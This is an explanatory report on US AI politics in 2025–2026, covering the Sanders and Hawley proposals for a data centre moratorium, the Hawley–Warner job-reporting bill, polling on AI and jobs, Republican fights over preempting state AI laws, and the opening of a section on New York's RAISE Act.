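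PJM had not made that change by November, when consumer advocates from its member states joined the monitor in asking it to postpone the auction due in December. They warned that holding the auction with data centres still in the forecast could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

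## Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley: jobs, data centres and the case against AI companies

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, both campaign against AI companies largely on behalf of workers. By November 2026 both had called for a national moratorium on building data centres, and both want more than a promise that data centres will pay for their own electricity. They disagree about what should end the moratorium, and Sanders says far more than Hawley about human extinction.

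### Sanders's moratorium

Sanders first called for a moratorium on building AI data centres on 16 December 2025, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). In a short video, he asked who was pushing AI so aggressively and what it would do to the working class, and warned that millions of children were getting emotional support from AI and becoming isolated from other people (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction*). Futurism reports that he also criticised the ambitions of billionaires such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He argued that a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

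The same month, more than 200 advocacy groups led by the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch wrote to Congress asking for a moratorium. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report that Sanders's office republished, describes their letter. The groups were concerned about electricity bills, which were not one of Sanders's three points. By the time he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, he had added electricity bills and the environment to his case.

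The bill would stop companies from building AI data centres or upgrading existing ones, though they could keep running those they have. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which Sanders does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI, either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. This second test would cover a large modern data centre even if its owner denied using it for AI.

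The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, take no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities they affect.

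Congress would also have to expressly declare the moratorium over. Politicians in both parties already say they want to protect people from higher electricity bills, but other conditions might be impossible to meet. No government has found a way to ensure that a new technology displaces no workers, so if that condition is read strictly, the "reasonable pause" Sanders promises could become permanent.

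### Jobs, billionaires and loss of control

Sanders opens the bill with ten warnings about AI, mostly in the words of the people who build or sell it. Six are about work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Jim Farley, the head of Ford, expects it to eliminate half of America's white-collar jobs within a decade. Sanders gives the wealth of five of the men he names, from $101 billion for Bill Gates to $827 billion for Elon Musk. Only one of the ten warnings includes a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which Geoffrey Hinton thinks is 10–20%.

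Sanders links job losses to extinction risk by blaming billionaires for both. He argues that a handful of very rich people are making decisions that could put everyone else out of work and perhaps kill them, and that they will not stop by themselves because they profit from continuing. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still accept the argument about jobs and support the same bill.

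However, solving one problem would not solve the other. A law that shared out AI companies' profits would do nothing to control a superintelligence, and a perfectly obedient AI could still put millions of people out of work. A data centre moratorium addresses both problems only because companies need more computing power to automate jobs and to build more capable systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reports that Sanders targeted data centres to slow AI down.

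Sanders treats the executives' predictions as admissions, but some of them may be sales talk. A company head who says that AI will soon replace most office workers is advertising a product as well as giving a warning, which makes the prediction weaker evidence.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York who drafted the bill with Sanders, put less emphasis on human survival. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, warned of a race to "build an AI that destroys the planet". In it, Ocasio-Cortez talked about government surveillance, sexually explicit deepfakes and electricity bills. She did mention the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but such harm need not involve deaths.

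Three months later, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, listed the bill's aims in almost the same words, but replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". The legislative tracker LegiScan lists the two bills as the same, so she seems to have changed only how she presented the bill.

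### Support and doubts among Democrats

Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all from among the House's more than 200 Democrats. The cosponsors included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for national action that week.

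Many Democrats who wanted to act on AI proposed milder measures. Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, proposed a tax on large technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes support from the leaders of the Teamsters and a large teachers' union. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill in October to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Both senators would help people after AI takes their jobs, whereas Sanders wants Congress to prevent the losses before anyone builds another data centre.

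Raphael Warnock of Georgia backed a moratorium for his state alone in August, after meeting residents near a proposed OpenAI site, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Under his proposal, projects could go ahead if they did not pollute, raise bills or depend on secret deals. These conditions address the local effects of data centres and would not make AI itself safer.

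Some on the left thought opposing data centres would help Democrats politically. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argued that this opposition could widen the party's appeal by bringing together rural and urban communities. After the midterms, Sanders wrote that most Americans wanted a moratorium and that Democrats had "no more excuses".

On 17 November, House Democrats and two newly elected members held a press conference with Food & Water Watch to urge Congress to pass the bill. Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centres were straining the grid and damaging people's health while energy prices were already "sky high" (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). McGovern accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". Sanders wrote the bill to slow AI down, but some of its supporters had come to see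 it mainly as a response to the cost and nuisance of data centres.

### Hawley's bills

Hawley's best-known AI bill would not stop anyone from doing anything. He and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in the U.S. Senate on 5 November 2025. It would require every company listed on a stock exchange, and every federal agency, to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would have to count:

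- the people they laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- the people they hired because of AI
- the jobs that had recently been occupied and that they decided not to refill because of AI
- the people they were retraining because of AI.

AI must be a "substantial" reason in each case, a term the senators did not define. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which private companies must also report, based on factors such as their number of employees. It would publish the figures every quarter and estimate the net effect on jobs twice a year. The bill sets no penalty for a false or missing report.

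Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) presented the bill as a sign of concern in both parties while the Trump administration was championing AI. In a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), Hawley said AI was already replacing American workers and that experts thought it could push unemployment as high as 10–20% within five years. He wanted AI to work "for the people, not the other way around".

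Hawley also objects to AI on religious grounds. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and contrasted it with a Christian belief in the worth of ordinary people and their work. This objection would apply even to an AI system that never harmed anyone but left people with nothing useful to do.

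His other proposals deal with the companies' costs and legal responsibility. The GRID Act, which he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in February 2026, would make data centres use their own power sources and disclose how much power they consume. A bill he introduced in September would end special tax breaks for data centres in low-income areas. Newsweek reports that he also opened an investigation into OpenAI after an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. At a Senate hearing on autonomous AI agents, he asked "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

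A week after the midterms, Hawley went further and called for a national moratorium on data centres, which no Republican senator had backed before. His list of things Republicans should do before they lost their Senate majority also included suspending the petrol tax and cutting off funds to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*).

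### What people expect AI to do to jobs

Both senators are talking about a fall in job opportunities that most Americans already expect. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 7% expected more jobs. Among people born between 1997 and 2008, who are starting their careers, 81% expected fewer.

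People were much less worried about their own jobs. Among workers, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 78% | 73% | 61% | 70% |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 24% | 34% | 26% | 30% |

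Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs in general, but no more likely to fear for their own. If Democrats were more pessimistic because they worked in more vulnerable occupations, they should also have been more worried about their own jobs. More likely, the question about jobs in general partly measures what people think of AI as a whole, which had started to divide the parties by that spring.

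Sanders and Hawley both speak up for the working class, but in the same poll, white-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to be concerned about AI's effect on their own jobs (32% compared with 22%). The two groups were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs overall.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that the government should make protecting workers a priority. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on economic growth and competing with China, which suggests that Hawley would find it harder to persuade Republicans to accept a moratorium than Sanders would to persuade Democrats.

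Jobs can also be an argument for data centres. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their community and 24% supported it. Of the supporters, 77% gave job creation as a reason. A moratorium would immediately take jobs away from construction workers to protect other people's jobs later.

### Has AI cost jobs yet?

The evidence that AI is causing job losses is weaker than the fear of them would suggest. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. A Statistics Canada study reported in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also having trouble getting hired in jobs with little exposure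 to AI, so something else probably caused part of the decline.

Experts told a Senate subcommittee much the same in July. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) quotes Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, who said the figures for young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. Some of the slowdown may have begun before companies released the main generative AI models. Another witness, Justin Heck, warned that automating the harder parts of a job could stop junior staff from learning the skills they need to become managers.

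None of this refutes the two senators, who are mostly talking about the future. A technology could have little effect on employment until it can do a whole job, and then have a large one. But Hawley overstated the evidence when he said AI was "already replacing American workers". That may have been true of particular companies, but economists could not find the effect in the national figures.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, Hawley and Warner's bill would also leave some of its effect unreported. Companies would report a job they left empty after someone quit, but not a new job they would have created if AI had not done the work. For example, a growing company could double its output without hiring any graduates and have nothing to report.

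### Can employers tell which layoffs are due to AI?

The main criticism of the bill is that companies often cannot say why they cut a job. A firm that loses a big customer might dismiss ten of its 50 support staff and give the others a chatbot so that they can keep up. It could honestly report ten layoffs due to AI, or none. Companies might also choose the answer that suits them, either blaming AI to look modern to investors or denying its role to avoid a quarrel with unions. The bill does not define "substantial" and sets no penalty, so the published totals could reflect companies' public relations as much as AI's effect on jobs.

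A common definition would help. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, asked at the July hearing for standards that would let researchers "compare apples to apples". To rely less on employers' explanations, Palagashvili suggested that government statisticians link companies' survey answers about AI to records of their hiring and wages, then compare companies that use AI with those that do not. Any differences might still not be due to AI, because companies that adopt it may differ from their rivals in other ways.

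Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, have proposed a bill that is closer to this. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data voluntarily. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but they would not have to decide how many of the lost jobs were due to it.

Hawley and Warner's defenders can reply that imperfect reports are better than guesses. If companies overstate AI's role by about the same amount every quarter, a sudden rise in the reported figures would still be informative. New York may provide a test. In June 2026 its legislature passed a bill that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report once a year on how AI affects their hiring, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, the bill's supporters were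 still waiting for the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

### Would construction move abroad?

Opponents of a national moratorium argue that companies would build their data centres in other countries, so Americans would lose the investment and AI would be no safer. President Trump makes a version of this argument when he objects that slowing down would give China an advantage.

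Sanders anticipated that companies might build data centres abroad, so his bill includes an export ban. The Commerce Department would have to block sales of AI chips and other computing hardware for AI to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so the ban would make it much harder to build the same data centre in Canada or the Gulf.

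The reply addresses the concern about companies leaving America better than the concern about Chinese competition. China makes some AI chips of its own, and an export ban would give it more reason to improve them. The ban would also cut off allies such as Britain and Japan, because hardly any country both approves AI products before release and guarantees workers a share of the profits. American chip companies would lose most of their foreign customers, and the moratorium would also reduce their sales at home.

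In the bill, Sanders quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in support of a pause, but both said they would back one if other countries slowed down too. Sanders would have America stop first and use the export ban to press other countries to follow. That might work if they depend heavily enough on American hardware, but it is riskier than the joint slowdown the two executives described.

Matt Hasan, an economist who spoke to Newsweek, accepted the complaint about electricity costs but called a national moratorium "blunt and economically costly". He would make developers pay for the extra power and transmission they need. That would answer Hawley's main objection to data centres but would not satisfy Sanders, because AI companies can afford the extra cost and would go on developing AI.

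### Two different moratoriums

Hawley's spokesperson told Merino that the moratorium should last until Congress passed a bill of rights guaranteeing "no rate increases". Sanders also wants to protect ratepayers, but that is only one of his many conditions. Under Hawley's condition, construction could resume with no new rules on AI safety, union jobs or who owns the profits. Congress would still find it hard to give the guarantee if Hawley means it literally, because data centres are only one cause of rising rates.

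Congress was already moving towards a milder solution. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to debate a large energy bill that would make data centre developers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The bill would also speed up approval of all kinds of energy projects, so the vote is a poor guide to senators' views on data centres.

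The two senators also treat extinction differently. Sanders quotes Hinton's estimate in the bill, along with a call from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Hawley usually talks about harm that people would survive and could take to court, as when he asks who is liable when AI goes rogue.

In September 2025, however, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced AI systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release, partly to assess whether people could lose control of them. The bill resembles Sanders's demand for government approval and could do more about extinction risk than Hawley's moratorium. Hawley left it off the list of priorities after the midterms.

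### Where the bills stood

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Neither version had left committee by late August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Hawley and Warner's bill was also still in committee on 1 September, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), although it had gained a House companion, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

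| Proposal | Introduced | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's moratorium, Senate | 25 March 2026 | Commerce Committee |
| Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium, House | 24 June 2026 | Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees |
| Hawley and Warner's job reports, Senate | 5 November 2025 | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee |
| Job reports, House | 18 June 2026 | Introduced |
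| Hawley's moratorium | – | Public call in November 2026 |

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The moratorium should then have better prospects in the House, where Democrats won a large majority and Pallone is in line to lead the committee that has been holding the bill. Democrats will also control the Senate, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need many Republican senators besides Hawley.

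## The Republican dispute over state AI laws and data centres

Hawley's November 2026 call for a moratorium followed more than a year of argument among Republicans about who should control AI. The argument began over whether the federal government should override state AI laws, as Trump's advisers and the AI industry wanted but many Republicans in the states did not. In 2026 it spread to data centres, which Trump ended up defending while Republican candidates distanced themselves.

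### The ten-year ban of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to Trump's main budget bill that would have blocked most state and local regulation of AI for ten years. Congress had passed very few AI laws, so the ban would have suspended the states' rules without replacing them. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

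Supporters said that only the federal government should regulate AI. According to *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025), Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, wanted to keep states from overregulating AI and to promote the American industry. Vice President JD Vance argued that overriding state laws would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Schneier, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, took this remark as a sign that the issue was becoming partisan.

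Under the Senate Republicans' version of the ban, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would have risked its share of a $42 billion programme to expand broadband. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement on behalf of the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, called this an impossible choice.

The most damaging opposition came from Republicans. In a letter dated 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill and agreed that America should beat China in AI, but they wanted to keep the laws their states had already passed. Arkansas had prohibited sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required disclosure when someone was dealing with an AI. The governors said that burying such a ban in a budget bill without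 public debate was "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". Forty state attorneys general also opposed the provision, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. They agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, such as those protecting children. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and still influential among Trump's supporters, was among those who complained to Blackburn's office. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Bannon objected to letting "these tech bros" go a decade without regulation. Blackburn abandoned the deal within 24 hours. In a speech quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she told the Senate that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on privacy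 and AI, and that "it is our states" that had passed them.

Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and early on 1 July the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because Republicans who liked it had little reason to defend it once it was certain to lose. Even Cruz, who had proposed the ban, voted to remove it. The only vote against the amendment came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

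The real contest was much closer. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled. If every other Republican had voted against the amendment, it would have failed 50–50. Blackburn's change of mind may therefore have been decisive.

### Later attempts at an override

Republican leaders tried again that November. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes their plan to use the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the plan on Truth Social, his social media site. Hawley and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, spoke out against it, and a group of House members wrote to both parties' leaders to oppose it (Matsui, 2025).

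The plan failed in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits an alliance of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters such as Bannon and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders with defeating it. They disagreed about much else, but all objected to cancelling state rules without a strong federal standard to replace them.

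Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. It called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", as quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect methods. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the broadband money. It also directed officials to draft a national framework for Congress, according to FGS Global (2025), another consultancy. The override that officials were to recommend excluded child-safety laws, which met one of the critics' main objections.

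The White House sent Congress a framework in March 2026, but Republicans could not agree on what to do with it. According to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026), they disagreed about whether online platforms should be liable for harm to children, how to protect creators whose work AI companies use for training, and what to do about data centres.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws had failed for lack of a federal standard. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that included one. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In Roll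 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill, later cut to five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Override in the annual defence bill | Republican leaders failed to get it in |
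| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Took effect, but could not repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework | No law by late October |
| June 2026 | Draft with a three-year freeze and audits | No law by late October |

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower laws. They had mostly given up on holding developers responsible for biased systems and turned to regulating employers' use of AI and chatbots that talk to children. Some states also required developers to take steps meant to prevent a catastrophe. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which treats a court fight over Colorado's law as the test case.

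### The case for data centres

Trump argues that data centres make the country richer and keep it ahead of China. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that communities should refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", and that those wanting lower taxes and plentiful jobs should "let Data Reign". In the same post, he compared the industry to the goose that laid golden eggs and said China "could not be happier" about the opposition (Griffing, 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*). Earlier that month he had said Texas would be making a mistake if it turned data centres away, because the industry "could be bigger than oil" (Goldenstein, 2026).

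Other supporters spoke of American workers. The Jerusalem Post quotes Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator from Montana, who listed data centres after timber mills, mines and factories among the industries that political campaigns had destroyed. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) summarises the investor Gavin Baker's more detailed argument that building data centres employs electricians, plumbers and welders, and that the centres can pay large amounts of property tax. In Quincy, a town in Washington state, they make up more than half of the local property-tax base. Baker also accepted some of the critics' demands. He wanted new data centres to save water with closed-loop cooling and to pay, through special tariffs, for the power stations and grid capacity they need.

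Trump's claim about growth is well supported. Investment in AI computing reached about 1.4% of American economic output in early 2026, twice the share a year earlier, according to *Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'* (Gioino, 2026).

The claim about jobs holds mainly for construction. A $10 billion project in Lebanon, Indiana, employs more than 4,000 construction workers at its peak but will need only about 300 permanent staff. That is one permanent job for every $33 million spent, compared with one for every $54 million in Virginia. Whether the promise of lower taxes holds depends on the tax breaks a state offers to attract data centres. A town can gain property tax while its state loses revenue, and at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year through tax breaks for the industry.

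The argument about China depends on how many data centres America builds in total. If one county refuses a data centre and another accepts it, America has lost nothing to China, and Trump wrote that plenty of other places wanted them. His warning would apply only if so many places refused that companies ran out of suitable sites, so it is a better argument against a national moratorium than against one town's decision.

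### The case against them on the right

Republican critics of AI policy disagree about how much regulation they want, but most of them base their case on states' rights. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, did not sign the governors' letter of June 2025, but that November he called overriding state AI laws a subsidy to large technology companies. He argued that it would stop states from protecting children against predatory apps or limiting data centres' demands on electricity and water.

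Bannon and his allies worry more about jobs. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025), quoting Axios, describes their fear that AI and robots would take the jobs of working-class Trump voters before the country could prepare. In a January 2026 interview for The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington' With Steve Bannon* (2026), Bannon called the struggle for the president's attention "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". He opposed Trump's policy but was trying to keep Trump's goodwill, which may be why he criticised "tech bros" and not the president.

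Opposition to particular data centres is more practical. Gioino found that conservatives who usually favour deregulation were going to town meetings to defend property rights. They distrusted billionaires from elsewhere, and many also worried about electricity bills, water and land use. State legislators hear these complaints directly. Republicans in states including Ohio, Oklahoma, Virginia and Georgia broke with Trump over data centres, according to AlterNet's *MAGA Republicans fume as Trump 'gives away the farm to Big Tech'*. Kendal Sacchieri, an Oklahoma state senator, said, "I just don't understand my Republican Party on this one."

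Republican leaders wanted Congress to override state laws on AI, yet in December 2025 many of them argued that states and towns should decide about data centres, according to E&E News' *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP*. A Republican could defend both positions, since a data centre affects its neighbours while an AI model is used in every state. But letting towns decide meant accepting that some would reject data centres, and by summer 2026 Trump was unwilling to do that.

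By then many Republican candidates had moved away from him. According to FlowingData's description of a Washington Post analysis of politicians' newsletters and social media posts, Republicans had mostly talked about the benefits of data centres until early 2026, when their messages turned negative. The shift became obvious in August, after the party's Senate campaign committee warned that the party could lose a seat in Ohio over the issue. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, called for a one-year moratorium in the state. Tom Barrett, a Michigan congressman, attacked "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to protect local control, according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026).

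Trump's post two weeks later made that retreat harder. Tim Burchett, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, responded "I guess I'm backwards and poor" (Mediaite, *I Guess I'm Backwards and Poor*). Some candidates had presumably changed position for electoral reasons and could change back, but Burchett had little to gain from contradicting the president.

### What the White House offered ratepayers

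Trump had recognised the problem of electricity bills before most Republicans in Congress did. In January 2026 he wrote that technology companies must "pay their own way" and mentioned a forthcoming initiative from Microsoft. The Gazette described this as a change of approach, prompted by opposition in places that otherwise supported him. In March the companies made a White House pledge to pay for their power and grid upgrades.

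The administration also asked Congress for a law to ensure that households did not pay more for electricity because of new AI data centres. It made the request in its March framework, which was lenient about most AI regulation, according to E&E News' *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*. A week later, *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) reported that the two House Republicans whose committees would have handled such a law did not expect to act soon.

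No bill had passed when the Senate began its last week before the midterms. News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) described the only measure with a plausible chance of passing as "relatively toothless". The Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Jon Husted of Ohio, failed, and senators agreed to debate a broader energy bill only after the election.

Only the pledge remained, and PJM's market monitor thought the companies could not keep it under the existing auction rules. Trump nevertheless told an interviewer in August that data centres were not taking power from the grid and were "making their own power plants", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). Some companies do build their own plants, but many of the largest data centres depend on the grid. Republican candidates had been asked to defend data centres on the basis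 of a pledge whose effect voters could not see on their bills.

### Superintelligence and extinction

Trump talks about superintelligence more than almost any other politician, but he uses the word for all AI, including existing systems. In September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's reporting. When he called for caution, he again relied on voluntary promises. Another issue of *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that on 29 September the heads of AI companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which he described as "morally binding".

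Bannon comes closest among the prominent Republican critics to treating superintelligence as a danger to everyone. In October 2025 he joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a call to prohibit it. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies wrote to the president, asking him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the prevailing view inside the White House was that America would win the race by regulating lightly. In early June Trump did order some additional oversight of AI companies, though it is unclear whether the letter influenced him.

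The governors' letter refers to protecting people from misuse and to rules for safety and fairness, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. DeSantis's November 2025 statement was also about other issues: children, copyright, free speech and local resources. The override still matters to people who fear extinction, because it could cancel the state laws that require developers to guard against catastrophe. Someone who opposed the override to protect Arkansas's deepfake rules also helped preserve the laws on catastrophe, intentionally or not.

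In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who, as of November, had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly all of the senators but checked the House less thoroughly. A senator can also call the risk serious and never campaign on it. The totals do not show how many of these members are Republicans.

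### Newsweek's scorecard of Congress

Despite this disagreement, Republicans in Congress still favoured data centres on average. Newsweek used votes, sponsored bills and public statements to rate every sitting member on five AI topics, on a scale from 1 (AI Skeptic) to 5 (AI Booster). *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) gives average scores on data centres of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. The parties were close on the other four topics, which were safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. On national security, for example, *Media Monitor* gives averages of 3.9 and 4.4.

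An earlier count by the news site NOTUS makes the parties look further apart. In June its reporter Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their general attitude to AI. Nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical, while less than 15% of either party took the opposite view. Both results can be right, because one party can average slightly above the middle of a scale and the other slightly below it even though most of their members fall into opposite camps. Mathur also used only three categories and called the method subjective. About a dozen Democrats were reclassified from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected, so the original count had shown an even wider divide.

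The scorecard is consistent with the rebellion for several reasons. An average of 3.64 is only moderately favourable, and is compatible with opposition from some members, such as Burchett and Hawley. The scores also reflect members' records over time, so a Republican who had voted with the industry for years and turned against data centres in August would still score as a supporter. Most of the rebels were governors, state legislators, activists and candidates rather than members of Congress.

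Republicans in Congress seldom decide where a data centre goes, and those who oppose Trump risk a primary challenge. State and local politicians have to answer to the people who live near the data centres. In an Annenberg survey reported by Axios, 54% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community, compared with 61% of all Americans. Republican voters were therefore much closer to other voters on data centres than Republicans in Congress were to Democrats.

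Newsweek also reported that incumbents who supported AI were the most likely to lose in November. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 had booster scores. But most Republicans support AI, so most of the losers would have had booster scores even if the issue had no effect. If NOTUS's 70% is roughly right for the whole party, 13 or more of 15 losers would be boosters by chance about one time in eight. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores. Members who lost also tended to represent closely divided places, where a bad year for the party would have put them at risk whatever their views on data centres.

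## The New York primary of 2026 and the AI industry's campaign money

Supporters of a federal override had their own super PACs. The largest network, Leading the Future, spent more than a fifth of its money trying to keep one state legislator, Alex Bores, out of Congress. Bores had co-written New York's main AI safety law and was running for the House in the 12th district, which covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. A rival network with money from Anthropic spent even more to support him. On 23 June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law.

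### The RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. It requires large companies that develop the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

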